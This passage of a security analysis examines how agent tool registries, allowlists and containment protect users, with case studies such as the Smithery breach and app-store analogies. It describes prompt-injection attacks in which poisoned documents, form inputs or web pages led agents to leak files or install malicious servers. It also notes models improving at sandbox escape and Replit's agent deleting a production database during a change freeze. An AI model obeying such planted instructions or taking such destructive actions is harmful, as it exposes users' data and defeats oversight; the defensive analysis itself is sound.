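Remote servers need even less to get onto the list, because Microsoft lets users register one with a single command that gives its address. The proxy can still control and log calls to the server, but a signed package and a separate Windows account can't constrain a program running on somebody else's computer.

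In March 2026, Origin found the registry only in test versions of Windows, behind a setting that was off by default. Windows came with 11 servers of its own. Developers did not have to register their servers, so a host application could still start a package like postmark-mcp directly, without the proxy or the separate account.

Microsoft then turned to limiting agents themselves. In June, *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer states what an agent may access, and Windows enforces those limits. MXC's lighter form restricts the files and network addresses that a process can reach, and suits code that a model has just written. The heavier form gives the agent its own account, desktop and clipboard. Microsoft also plans a form based on small virtual machines, because researchers have found that models are getting better at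 escaping sandboxes.

Early versions of MXC had serious gaps. InfoQ (2026) relayed a report that Microsoft warned in its documentation against treating MXC profiles as security boundaries, and that the filter on outgoing network traffic did not yet work. On 7 October, JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026) reported that MXC was generally available on Windows 11 and could control files and networks. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot already supported it, and Anthropic's tools were due to follow. The article relays Microsoft's announcement and cites no independent test.

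In May 2026, Microsoft's page for agent developers, *The secure, open platform for AI and agents*, still featured the registry. By November its counterpart, *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, led with MXC and didn't mention the registry. A developer who built a server for the registry would have reason to wonder whether Microsoft has dropped it, though the omission doesn't prove that it has.

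### Private registries and gateways

Companies have had more success at controlling tools through the coding agents their employees use. A company can set up a private registry, its own list of approved servers, and configure GitHub Copilot to run only those. GitHub said in *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) that for local servers Copilot compared only the server's ID against the list, and that it would also compare commands and settings from October 2025.

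That fix did not arrive as planned. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) said that a check on the addresses of remote servers would follow, but GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement*, as it stood in August 2026, says that enforcement relies only on names and IDs, and that a user can get around it by editing a configuration file. GitHub now recommends a different method, announced that month in its *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026). This method uses a central settings file that can identify servers by address or command, and it blocks any server whose configuration it can't verify.

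Blocking when in doubt could leave programmers without their tools during an outage. According to Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist*, if the coding agent Amp can't reach the company's registry, it blocks every MCP server it would otherwise start. Amp's check also approves a local package by name and not by version, so it wouldn't have distinguished the clean releases of postmark-mcp from the malicious ones.

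A company can also have agents reach all their tools through a gateway, a program that applies the company's rules in one place. JFrog's *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings* describes one version. An administrator approves servers in JFrog's catalogue, and JFrog generates an allowlist that lets the coding agent run JFrog's launcher. The company then maintains its choices in the catalogue without listing each server in the agent's settings.

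Some of these controls have come with less choice for individuals. Cline, one of the coding agents whose marketplaces OX Security criticised, no longer lets users browse and install servers from a marketplace in its VS Code extension. Companies can still keep an allowlist and supply remote servers to their staff, according to Cline's *MCP Server Controls*.

### One allowlist, line by line

Claude Code lets anyone connect any server by default. Suppose a company wants its programmers to use only its own mail server and one calendar package. An administrator could put this in the company's managed settings, which employees can't override:

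```json
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mail.example.com/*" },
    { "serverCommand": ["npx", "-y", "calendar-server@2.3.1"] }
  ]
}
```

Anthropic says that without the first setting, Claude Code merges allowlists from several places, including the employee's own settings file. The employee could then add any server to the allowlist.

Before loading a server that a programmer has added, Claude Code combines the lists that apply and checks the denylist. A match there blocks the server, even if it is also on the allowlist. If there is no match, Claude Code checks the allowlist. Because this allowlist contains an address, every remote server a programmer adds must match an address on it. A few built-in servers, such as the one that controls Chrome, skip the allowlist.

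Claude Code can match a server by its name, address or command, but not by a hash of its files.

| Match on | What it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Servers with other labels | Any server to which someone gives an approved label |
| Address | Servers elsewhere on the internet | New code or descriptions at the same address |
| Command | Other programs, packages and arguments | Changed files behind the same command |
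| Hash (not offered) | Changed files | Files that were malicious when the company approved them |

The name is only a label that the user chooses. If the company had written `{ "serverName": "github" }` and nothing else, a programmer could add the unknown developer's weather server, call it `github`, and use it. She might even break the rule by accident, since a configuration file copied from a stranger could already contain that label. Anthropic warns that a name entry, on either list, "is not a security control".

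Commands are a better basis for an allowlist because every argument must match in order. The version number in the example is part of an argument, so the allowlist also pins the calendar package to that version. A company that approved postmark-mcp on 16 September 2025 without a version number would have admitted the malicious release the next day.

Even the pinned command doesn't fully control what code runs. Its dependencies can change, as Corelight found with its own server. Claude Code also doesn't compare environment variables (settings passed to a program when it starts), and some of them change what code the program loads. For a command such as `node server.js`, Claude Code compares the file's name but not its contents.

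An administrator can close the environment gap by deploying a file called `managed-mcp.json`, which supplies complete configurations for a fixed set of servers and blocks any that employees add. Servers that employees had already set up stop loading the next time they start Claude Code. No message appears saying that company policy is the reason, so employees may lose time trying to repair tools that aren't broken.

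### Admitting more tools and limiting the harm

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) distinguishes attackers who plant instructions in legitimate data, attackers who distribute compromised servers, and agents that do harm unintentionally. An allowlist mainly helps against compromised servers. It doesn't stop an approved mail server from delivering a malicious email to the model. Limiting what the agent can do works in all three cases because it doesn't depend on where the bad instruction came from.

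Noma Security, which sells protection for agents, argues that such limits should come first. It analysed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for eight kinds of risky ability. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports that most of the widely used skills had at least one of these abilities, and that a typical large company's agents have access to well over a hundred high-risk tools.

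These counts sound worse than they are, because the most common risk was the ability to change data, which a calendar tool needs to add an event. Noma's findings on combinations are more useful. Of the servers that could communicate with the outside, half also took in untrusted content and had access to sensitive data. Each server in that half has Willison's "lethal trifecta" before the user connects anything else.

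In one of Noma's examples, ContextCrush, a programmer asks Cursor for help and the agent fetches documentation that an attacker has poisoned with instructions to read local files and copy them into a GitHub issue the attacker controls. In another, ForcedLeak, an attacker submits instructions through a Salesforce customer enquiry form. When an employee asks the company's agent to process the enquiry, the agent retrieves private records and sends them out in the address of an image. The image's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted domains, so an allowlist of destinations also failed to stop the attack.

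Help Net Security calls the examples real incidents but names no victims of these two. It also says some of the dangerous patterns need no attacker, but one of its examples is a coding assistant that an attacker hijacked through a malicious code contribution. The better example is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database during a freeze on changes.

Noma recommends limiting the agent's abilities, how much it does without asking, and whose credentials it uses. Under its scheme, an agent with broad abilities stays manageable if a person approves its actions. That assumes the person can recognise a bad action, which users in the Invariant Labs demonstrations had little chance of doing.

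Narrow credentials rely less on the user's attention. An agent could use a credential that expires after an hour, or one that lets it create email drafts but not send them. With the draft-only credential, the altered message in the email-shadowing attack would have stayed in the user's drafts folder, with the attacker's address visible. But she would have to open and send every message herself, which removes some of the reason for having an agent.

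### Keeping the weather server away from the mail

A host application can also separate the three dangerous conditions. The request to check the weather and write to Ana could run in three sessions, each with its own context:

1. The first session has only the calendar server. It finds the lunch, and the host application passes on nothing but the date and place.
2. The second has only the weather server. The host application accepts one of two answers from it, "rain" or "no rain".
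3. The third has only the mail server. If the answer was "rain", it writes to Ana.

A hostile weather server could return a false forecast, but its description and any instructions in its results would never enter the session that sends mail. This would prevent tool shadowing by the weather server even if the model followed every instruction it read. The NSA guidance supports such separation, warning that overlapping contexts can leak or blend information.

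The assistant becomes less flexible in return. If the forecast shows the storm passing by one o'clock, that fact doesn't reach the third session, which suggests an indoor table anyway. Someone also has to decide in advance which facts may pass from one session to the next, which is easy for a lunch but hard for a request like "sort out my travel problems".

The mail server still meets all three conditions by itself. If a company banned every session that combined all three, half of the servers in Noma's sample that communicate outward would break the rule on their own. Their developers would have to split them up or remove functions. That share is only a rough guide to how much usefulness a company would lose, since some of those functions may matter little, but it suggests that strict separation would affect many ordinary tools.

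### When the publisher still matters

When a tool needs very little access, limits on the tool can replace most judgement about its publisher. A weather server that receives only a city name and returns one of two answers can't steal much, even if its developer is malicious. A host application could admit thousands of such tools without reviewing their developers, and the worst outcome would be a wrong forecast.

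Isolation would not have stopped the Postmark package from stealing email, because the theft used only the authority that an honest version needed. The package sent email through Postmark, so it needed the text of each message and permission to use the service. Running it under a separate Windows account would have protected the user's files but not her messages. Restricting its network access to Postmark would also have failed, because it stole the messages by sending blind copies through Postmark.

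Tools that handle payments or medical records have the same problem. Someone still has to judge the publisher or the code, and do so again when the code changes. Limits can reduce the number of tools that need this review, so a reviewer with little time could focus on the mail server and rely on the sandbox for the weather server.

The settings in the example above restrict MCP servers, but a skill may not need one. Help Net Security points out that a company can see an agent load a skill and later delete a file, but can only guess whether a particular instruction in the skill caused the deletion. Limits on the agent's actions would apply whichever instruction was responsible.

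### The bill for small firms and small developers

Reviewing a tool takes about the same time however many people use it. Suppose a company approves 20 servers, spending four hours on each at first and then half an hour a month checking its updates. That comes to 200 hours in the first year, or six minutes per employee in a company of 2,000 and 20 hours per employee in a company of ten. The smaller company would probably use fewer servers, but it may also have nobody who knows what to look for.

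The products can widen this gap. When GitHub brought allowlists to several more programming tools, it restricted them to customers on its Business and Enterprise plans (*MCP registry and allowlist controls for Copilot in JetBrains, Eclipse, and Xcode*, 2025). Administrators usually distribute files such as `managed-mcp.json` with device-management software, which a ten-person firm may not have. Containment that the operating system applies by default would help such firms most, because nobody would have to configure it. Microsoft promised this for servers listed in its registry, but in the preview the user first had to turn the whole feature on.

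Microsoft's conditions also create work for developers. A contained server must be a Windows `.exe` program in Microsoft's MSIX package format, so a hobbyist who wrote a short Python script has to convert and package it. In November 2025, Microsoft also announced a simpler format, the MCP bundle, but according to its documentation, bundles can't run contained and aren't available to agents by default. Microsoft explains that users must turn on a setting named "Reduce protections for agent connectors" to see such a server in the registry. Many people will reasonably decline, even if the server is harmless.

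Company allowlists spread the power to refuse a tool among thousands of employers. One company's refusal affects only its own staff, so no employer is a gatekeeper in the way Microsoft or OpenAI could be. But a new developer has to win approval from each company separately, usually through an employee willing to ask for the tool, while an established supplier may already have a contract and a security contact there.

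A firm that can't review tools itself will be tempted to copy somebody else's list, such as Docker's catalogue or an assistant maker's directory. Tools on that list will have been vetted better than the firm could manage alone. But if enough firms copy the same list, a developer whom Docker or Anthropic has not approved could be shut out of all of them at once.

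## The Smithery flaw and the risk of a single point of failure

Firms that rely on one operator's list also rely on that operator's security. In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked passwords and keys, got into the systems of Smithery, one of the early MCP registries. From there they could run commands on more than 3,000 applications, most of them MCP servers.

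### One unchecked setting

Smithery ran servers for developers as well as listing them. A developer put her code on GitHub with a short settings file, and Smithery built the code into a package and kept it running. Users could then connect to the server over the internet without installing anything.

One setting specified the folder that held the files for the build. Smithery did not check that this folder was inside the developer's own project, a flaw called path traversal. GitGuardian's researchers submitted a test server with this setting pointed at a folder on Smithery's build machine. The build then included the machine's private files, and the researchers' build instructions sent them out.

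One of those files contained a key for Fly.io, the cloud company whose computers ran the servers. Smithery used the key to store finished packages, but the key also allowed control of running machines. It gave access to 3,243 applications, including parts of Smithery's own service.

The researchers used this key to run a command with full administrator rights on one machine. They also recorded the requests arriving at a hosted server and found a key for Brave's search service in one of them. GitGuardian concluded that an attacker could have collected thousands of customers' keys to hundreds of services. It projected this from one recording, but the same method should have worked on the other servers. An attacker could also have changed the servers' answers to plant instructions for the model.

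GitGuardian found the flaw on 10 June and reported it on 13 June, once it had a complete demonstration. Smithery replied the same day, replaced the key on 14 June and finished the fix on 15 June. In the account it published in October, GitGuardian wrote that there was no evidence of misuse but did not explain how anyone had checked.

### Why the key opened everything

The usual checks on a tool would not have protected Smithery's users. An attacker with the key could have changed an honest developer's server without changing its name, address or published source code. A company allowlist that included the address would still have allowed the altered server.

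Smithery could have avoided this while still hosting thousands of servers in one place. Its build machine processed files from strangers and held a powerful key where a build could read it, and that key worked for every server. A key that could only store packages would have kept the researchers off the running machines. A separate key for each developer would have limited them to one developer's servers.

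Users' own keys made the possible damage worse. Most MCP servers log in to other services with fixed, long-lasting keys, according to GitGuardian, so a stolen Brave key would have kept working after Smithery replaced its own keys. OAuth, a standard for granting limited access, can restrict what a stolen credential allows, but storing many credentials together is still risky. Earlier in 2025, attackers had exploited how the sales software company Salesloft stored OAuth credentials for its customers' systems.

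### A command in the official software kits

Products on different hosts can still share a weakness. Many developers add MCP to their products using the project's official software kits. To start a local server, the product gives the kit a command, which the kit runs on the same computer.

The kit runs any command it receives. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but the command has already run. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published on 15 April 2026, argued that this exposed a large number of products to attack.

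This is harmless if the product's developer wrote the command, but dangerous if a stranger can supply it, for example on a website that lets customers add their own MCP servers. The command then runs on the website's computers, where it may be able to reach other customers' data.

OX Security's researchers ran commands on six live services with real users. On Letta AI, the web page offered only remote connections, but the system behind it still accepted local ones. They also found 915 publicly reachable copies of LangFlow, a program for building AI workflows, whose MCP settings required no login. Flowise, another workflow-building program, allowed only certain commands, but the researchers got around the restriction through the arguments of an allowed command.

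In the coding assistant Windsurf, hidden instructions on a web page led the model to add a malicious server to the user's settings, and Windsurf started the server without asking for permission.

OX Security, which sells a product that detects the problem, estimated its scale at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download count includes repeat installations and products in which no outsider can influence the command. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, raised the figure to more than 200,000 public servers, which OX Security had not claimed. The successful tests on live services are better evidence of a serious problem than any of these totals.

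### Expected behaviour, or a fault in the kit

Anthropic told OX Security that the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. This is a reasonable answer for coding assistants that let the user refuse a settings change proposed by the model. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* confirms that the other assistants with this issue, including Claude Code and Cursor, asked for at least one approval. However, users could approve the change without knowing what it would do.

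The answer doesn't apply to Windsurf, where the user had no chance to refuse, or to the websites, where the attacker both enters and approves the command.

Anthropic gave a different reason for not changing the kits. It considered their way of starting local servers a secure default, and said developers were responsible for checking any input they passed on. LangChain took the same view of its own library.

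The technical case for this is good. A local MCP server is a program, so the kit has to be able to start programs. Refusing commands that don't start a valid server would achieve little, since a malicious program can also be a working MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run".

OX Security's case rests on how many developers use the kits. A change in the kits could protect all of them, while the present arrangement relies on tens of thousands of people each noticing the same danger. Many of them are not security specialists. OX Security suggested several changes, and they differ in strength and in what they cost:

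- The product's developer could write a list of complete commands, and users could choose only from that list. This is the strongest protection, but users could no longer add a server the developer hadn't chosen.
- The kit could block high-risk commands by default, one of the proposals listed in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. OX Security's own success against Flowise shows how easily an attacker can get around a filter that looks only at the command.
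- The kit could require developers to turn on a clearly named "dangerous" setting before it would run commands supplied by users. An attack would still work on a product with the setting turned on, but its developer would have had a warning and a reviewer could search for the setting.

Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that the refusal to patch suggested a fix would break existing functions. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of OX Security disagreed, because developers who need arbitrary commands could still enable them. Making this dangerous feature opt-in looks worthwhile, because it would inconvenience some developers only once, when they updated their products, and wouldn't shut out any tool.

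### What changed after April

Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with local-server adapters, but left responsibility with developers. By July 2026, the maintainers' policy also stated that the kit's local connection "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to run a local server with fewer privileges must enforce that limit separately.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the protocol's July revision also shifts security work onto developers and the companies that use MCP. He reports that all four leading official kits supported the revision by the end of its first day. The project can therefore change its main kits very quickly when it decides to.

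The maintainers do treat the kits as a shared risk in one respect. When they learn of a flaw in one kit, they check whether the others have it too and try to publish the fixes together, because the first fix could show attackers how to exploit the kits that still have the flaw.

The products changed unevenly. LiteLLM released a fix, Letta AI and DocsGPT patched their hosted services, and Upsonic added a warning. In August 2026, OX Security's advisory still listed all versions of LangFlow and Windsurf as affected.

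### One registry or ten

Some invented numbers can illustrate the effect of concentration. Suppose one registry serves everyone and has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. Now suppose instead that ten registries each serve a tenth of users, and each has a 5% chance because it can afford less security.

The expected share of users exposed in a year is the chance of a compromise multiplied by the share of users affected, added up over the registries:

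one registry: 2% × 100% = 2%

ten registries: 10 × (5% × 10%) = 5%

The chance that at least one of the ten suffers a breach is much higher, provided that the breaches are independent:

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A user who gets all her tools from one registry is safer if it is the only registry, where her risk is 2% a year, than if it is one of ten, where her risk is 5%. If she gets tools from all ten, her risk is 40% a year.

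But a breach of the single registry exposes everyone at once. With ten independent registries, the chance that all of them are breached in the same year is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, and the chance that three or more are breached is only about 1.2%. People who worry about hospitals and banks all losing their tools on the same day could sensibly accept more small breaches to avoid that.

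The 2% may also be too low for the single registry. GitGuardian points out that a large concentration of servers is a valuable target, so attackers would probably put more effort into it. If the single registry's yearly risk rose above 5%, it would be worse than the ten registries on expected exposure too.

### When ten registries fail together

The advantage of having ten registries depends on them failing independently. Suppose they all use the same software kit, and a flaw in it has a 1% chance each year of exposing all ten. Each registry's total risk is still 5%, and the rest of that risk is independent. The chance that everyone is exposed at once rises from one in ten trillion to about one in a hundred.

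| Arrangement (invented figures) | Expected share of users exposed | Chance of at least one breach | Chance that everyone is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One registry | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Ten, all risks separate | 5% | 40% | about one in ten trillion |
| Ten, with a 1% shared risk | 5% | 34% | about 1% |
| Ten, all risks shared | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Sharing risks does not change the expected exposure, which depends only on each registry's total risk. But if the ten registries share all their risks, they are worse than the single registry on every measure in the table, and choosing among them does not protect users.

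A shared credential is also a single point of failure. Smithery's servers came from separate projects, but one key controlled the machines that ran them. Similarly, if a contractor had one key to ten registries' accounts at the same cloud company, stealing that key would expose the data of all ten.

Nearly every entry in the four competing tool lists that Li and Gao checked for dead links pointed to GitHub, so someone who could tamper with projects there could reach users of all four lists. Competing coding agents can also share a fault, as Plugin4Shell showed in four of them.

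So the number of operators is a poor measure of how independent they are. It is more useful to ask which code they share, who hosts them, and which keys, if stolen, would give an attacker access to more than one of them.

### Mistakes, outages and pressure

A central operator can also cut users off from tools even if no one attacks it. It could remove a legitimate tool by mistake, go offline, or give in to a government or company that wants a tool removed. If it sells its own tools, it may be tempted to favour them.

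None of the incidents described so far is a documented case of an outage, a mistaken removal or outside pressure at a central list of agent tools, so the evidence for these dangers is weaker than the evidence for breaches. But there is documentation of how some products would behave if one of them occurred.

Some agents, such as Amp, block MCP servers when they can't reach the registry's list. If many companies used agents like this with the same registry, one outage would cut them all off from their tools, even though the tools still worked. Letting agents use the last list they downloaded would avoid this, but they could then keep running a server that the registry had just removed as malicious.

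A mistaken removal would affect the most users where removal works best. If OpenAI removed an honest plugin by mistake, its developer would lose all her ChatGPT users as quickly as a thief would, and she would have to wait for the result of an appeal. If her users were split equally among ten separate lists, she would lose only a tenth of them when one list removed her plugin, but a thief removed from one list would also keep nine-tenths of his.

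### What a centre can do faster

Smithery's response shows the advantage of having one operator. Smithery fixed the flaw two days after GitGuardian's report, and the fix covered every hosted server without any work by their developers. If those developers had run their own servers with the same flaw, GitGuardian would have had to find each of them and persuade them to fix it.

OX Security faced roughly that task with the software kits. Because the kits did not change, it made more than 30 separate reports to other projects and companies. It told LangFlow's maintainers about the problem on 11 January 2026, and they acknowledged it directly on 18 March, more than nine weeks later. Even if the kits had changed, each product would have had to adopt the new version. Shared code can therefore spread a fault as widely as a central host does, but nobody has the power to fix every copy.

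A well-run central directory may also be better at rejecting bad tools. According to bdtechtalks, OX Security submitted a harmless test entry to 11 directories to show how a malicious one could run commands. Nine published it, Cline did not respond, and only GitHub rejected it. That rejection seems to conflict with OX Security's claim elsewhere that GitHub's registry had no review, and one submission can't show how reliable GitHub's checks are. But an attacker needs only one directory to publish a malicious tool to start reaching users, so each additional directory gives attackers another chance.

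Size alone doesn't guarantee expert staff, though. Smithery was already hosting thousands of servers when it failed to check a folder name.

Registries can share warnings about malicious tools without putting one operator in charge of every removal. The official MCP Registry, for example, marks servers as deleted, but the lists that copy from it can ignore those marks. A malicious server may therefore stay on some lists longer, but a developer removed by mistake can still reach users through those lists.

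## Android developer verification and the cost of entry for developers

Rules that keep malicious tools out can also put off honest developers, but agent tool directories are too new to show how many give up. Complaints about slow reviews at ChatGPT's directory come from people who applied, so they leave out developers who never did. Smartphone apps have a longer record. In August 2025, Google announced that it would verify the identity of Android developers even if they distribute their apps outside its store. Economists have also measured how developers responded to earlier changes in the rules for apps and handheld devices.

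### What Google requires

Android has long let users sideload apps, that is, install them from a website or another source outside the official store. *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) sets out Google's new rule that developers must verify their identity and register their apps before anyone can install those apps on a certified device. Certified devices are those Google has approved to run its services.

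A developer who offers a weather app on her own website would give Google her government ID and register the app's identifier, a unique name such as `org.example.weather`. When someone installs the app, the phone checks that a verified developer has registered that identifier. The check uses a system service that Google began adding to most Android devices in June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement* (2026).

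Frey compared the rule to an ID check at an airport, which is separate from the screening of bags. Google verifies who the developer is but does not review the app, so a verified developer can still release malware until someone catches it.

Google opened verification to all developers in March 2026. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the verification requirement took effect on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but only for participating stores. The original plan would have covered every app installed in those countries from September. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the global rollout will start in January 2027 with seven distributors, including Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and Xiaomi, and will reach all other sources over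 several months. As of late November 2026, the extension to those other sources, which worries independent developers most, had not begun.

### Fees, exemptions and a 24-hour wait

Full registration costs a one-time fee of $25, according to *Google Confirms Android Developer Verification Mandate*, a blog post by the app-marketing company FoxData. Students and hobbyists can instead open a limited account without paying or showing ID. Google first capped these accounts at 20 devices and later raised the cap to 50.

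| Developer's choice | Fee | Government ID | Who can install the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full registration | $25 once | Yes | Anyone |
| Limited account | None | No | Up to 50 authorized devices |
| No registration | None | No | Users who take extra steps |

A user can install an unregistered app in two ways, both of which require extra steps. One is to connect the phone to a computer and use Android Debug Bridge, a tool for programmers. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) describes the other, which Google calls the advanced flow. The user turns on a setting in the phone's developer options, authenticates herself and confirms that nobody is pressuring her. She then restarts the phone, waits 24 hours and returns to the setting, where she can allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

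The one-day wait is meant to counter scams in which a caller talks the victim through installing a fake banking app. It gives the victim time to hang up and ask someone they trust. It also affects the weather app's developer, because visitors to her website may not come back the next day to install the app. People who have already allowed unregistered apps indefinitely don't face the wait again, so the wait mostly affects developers whose users are new to sideloading.

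### Google's figures for malware and registered apps

Frey wrote that a recent Google analysis had found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than on Google Play, but she gave no method. Users can't work out their risk from a ratio alone. If one Play installation in 100,000 were malicious, the sideloaded rate would be one in 2,000, but if one in 1,000 were, it would be one in 20. The figure also combines scam websites with carefully run independent stores, and doesn't show how much of the malware an identity check would have stopped.

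Google's reasoning is stronger than its statistic. Google wants to stop people who release another harmful app as soon as it takes down the first, as one attacker did with skills on ClawHub. If publishing requires a verified identity, an attacker has to borrow, buy or steal a new one each time. Frey adds that identity checks on Google Play since 2023 have helped, but she gives no numbers. She also quotes support from Brazil's banking federation and ministries in Indonesia and Thailand, but their support isn't evidence that the rule works.

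An identity check does less against a first offence, such as the fake Postmark package, whose publisher apparently used his real name.

In November 2026, Google said that registered apps accounted for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. Help Net Security and Simons both attribute this figure to Google and report no independent check. Even if it is accurate, it is weak evidence about small developers, because popular apps account for most installs. For example, if 100 apps had a million installs each and 10,000 apps had 100 installs each, registering only the 100 popular apps would cover about 99% of installs but leave about 99% of the apps unregistered.

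### F-Droid's objections

According to Ticong's *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* (2025), F-Droid is a non-profit store that distributes only free and open-source Android apps and reviews them to exclude advertisements and trackers. F-Droid argues that its users already have a better safeguard than checks on developers' identities. heise's *F-Droid* explains that the store's process is designed to assure users that each app comes from the published source code and that nobody has tampered with it. Anyone can inspect that code, so F-Droid considers the author's identity irrelevant.

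That argument is reasonable for apps whose code someone reads. But publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked it for a well-hidden backdoor, and an identity check could still make it harder for a banned author to return.

The rule also creates a practical problem for F-Droid, which can't make the volunteers who write many of its apps register with Google. F-Droid wrote in September 2025 that if it registered the apps' identifiers itself, it would "effectively seize exclusive distribution rights to those applications". A developer might then need F-Droid's cooperation to release her own app elsewhere under the same identifier. F-Droid concluded that the rule "will end the F-Droid project" and similar sources of open-source apps.

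F-Droid also objects to the fee, the demand for government ID, and non-negotiable terms that Google can change. Google may only check identities today, but its power to decide which identities count could let it refuse developers later. F-Droid board member Marc Prud'hommeaux called this a "choke point". Anonymity is a separate concern. TechRepublic's *Google to Require Identity Verification for Android App Developers* reports that app users will not see the personal details that developers submit through the new console for apps outside Google Play. This protects volunteer developers from angry users, but Google would still have their names, which a court or government could demand.

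Google has since made several concessions. The advanced flow lets users install apps whose developers refuse to register, which was not part of Frey's announcement. Google has also published a guide for open-source registries, and it lets app stores register apps for developers who give permission. F-Droid could use this to register apps without claiming them as its own, although developers would still have to verify their identities.

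F-Droid predicted that developer verification would end the project. This prediction is untested, because it came before Google launched the advanced flow and the rule does not yet apply to all sources. F-Droid could plausibly survive with fewer new users. The number of people who start the advanced flow without finishing it would be useful evidence, but only Google can count them.

### More devices after platforms opened

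Boudreau (2010), in *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, studied 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004, before modern smartphones. He distinguished between two ways a platform's owner can open it. The owner can give outside companies access, for example by letting other manufacturers build devices that run its operating system. The owner can also give up some control over the platform itself.

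Giving independent hardware companies more access sped up the development of new devices by as much as five times, depending on how much access the platform owner gave and how. When the owner also gave up control, development sped up further, but the additional increase was only about a tenth as large.

The fivefold figure is the top of a range. Owners chose when to open their platforms and may have done so when demand was already growing, which makes the effect of openness hard to isolate. The study counts new devices, so it doesn't show whether they were safe or whether users were better off.

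The distinction between access and control may matter more for agent tools than the numbers do. Anthropic gave up sole control of MCP when it donated the protocol to a foundation, but the donation did not give any developer a place in Claude's directory. If Boudreau's result also holds for agent tools, easier admission to the large directories would increase the supply of new tools more than another change in who governs the protocol.

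### When Google might build the same app

Developers may also leave a market because they expect the platform's owner to enter it. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform‐owner entry and complementor responses*, found that Android developers innovated less on affected apps and raised those apps' prices as the threat of competition from Google grew.

Developers of the threatened apps kept innovating, but shifted their effort to new apps and to apps that Google didn't threaten. Wen and Zhu give two readings of this shift in their summary of the study. Google may have pushed developers into less lucrative areas and strengthened its own position. It may also have reduced wasted work, because many existing apps already did much the same thing. A fall in updates to threatened apps can't show which effect was larger, since users may gain from a new app or miss out on an improvement to the old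 one.

Outside developers aren't always discouraged when a platform owner releases a competing product. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation* (2016) studied Google Photos, which Google released in May 2015 when many photo apps already existed. The results supported an "attention spillover", in which the owner's product draws users' attention to the whole category and so benefits outside developers too. Both studies concern Google and Android but their results differ, so the effect of one new product may not hold for another.

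Developers who fear that the owner of an AI assistant will copy their tool might put less work into it, or choose a specialised task that the owner is unlikely to copy. For example, the developer of a travel planner might fear that OpenAI will add its own to ChatGPT.

### App exit and entry after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gave users rights over their data and required developers to protect that data, which raised developers' costs and could reduce their advertising income. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google Play every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019.

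The number of available apps fell by almost a million in 2018, or about 32%, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter before then, but 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018. Most had few users. The third of apps that left around the time the law took effect had an average combined market share of 3.3%.

The fall in new apps may have mattered more. Janßen and colleagues often discovered an app some months after its release, so the newest apps were undercounted in the raw data. They corrected for this by comparing groups of apps at the same age. On a logarithmic scale, the number of new apps after the law was lower by 0.639, which converts to a percentage as follows:

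change in entry = e^(−0.639) − 1 ≈ −47.2%

They then estimated how many of the missing apps would have become popular.

| New apps after GDPR | Change |
|---|---|
| All new apps | −47.2% |
| Apps that reached 10,000 installations | −43.7% |
| Apps that reached 100,000 installations | −40.0% |
| New apps' usage relative to the number of Android users | −45.3% |

The number of popular new apps fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. If developers could predict success, they would have abandoned only their weakest ideas, and the number of popular new apps would have hardly changed. Janßen and colleagues conclude that success is very hard to predict, so a rule that discourages half of all new apps also prevents nearly half of the future successes. The slightly smaller declines among popular apps suggest that developers had some idea which projects would do well.

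The paper also estimates that users would lose about 32% of the benefit they get from apps in the long run. This estimate assumes that the missing apps are a random selection, and it leaves out any privacy benefit that users don't notice. New apps did become somewhat less intrusive. The share requesting at least one privacy-sensitive permission fell from roughly 50% to 44%, though part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

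### How much of the decline was due to the law

The study's main weakness is that it has no proper control group. Developers around the world responded to GDPR, so Janßen and colleagues could not compare affected apps with unaffected ones. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 37.7% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU.

Google was also tightening its own rules in this period, but Janßen and colleagues argue that its main privacy measures came too early or too late to explain the sudden wave of exits. They also found that apps requesting sensitive permissions were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter as those requesting none. The apps that left had received fewer updates beforehand, which could mean that developers decided compliance wasn't worth the work, but could equally mean that the store was removing neglected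 apps.

The evidence on new apps is more convincing, because entry also fell by about half on Apple's App Store, where Google's rules did not apply. The Apple data cover only new apps, so they can't show whether existing apps left the store in similar numbers. The 2022 version is a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed.

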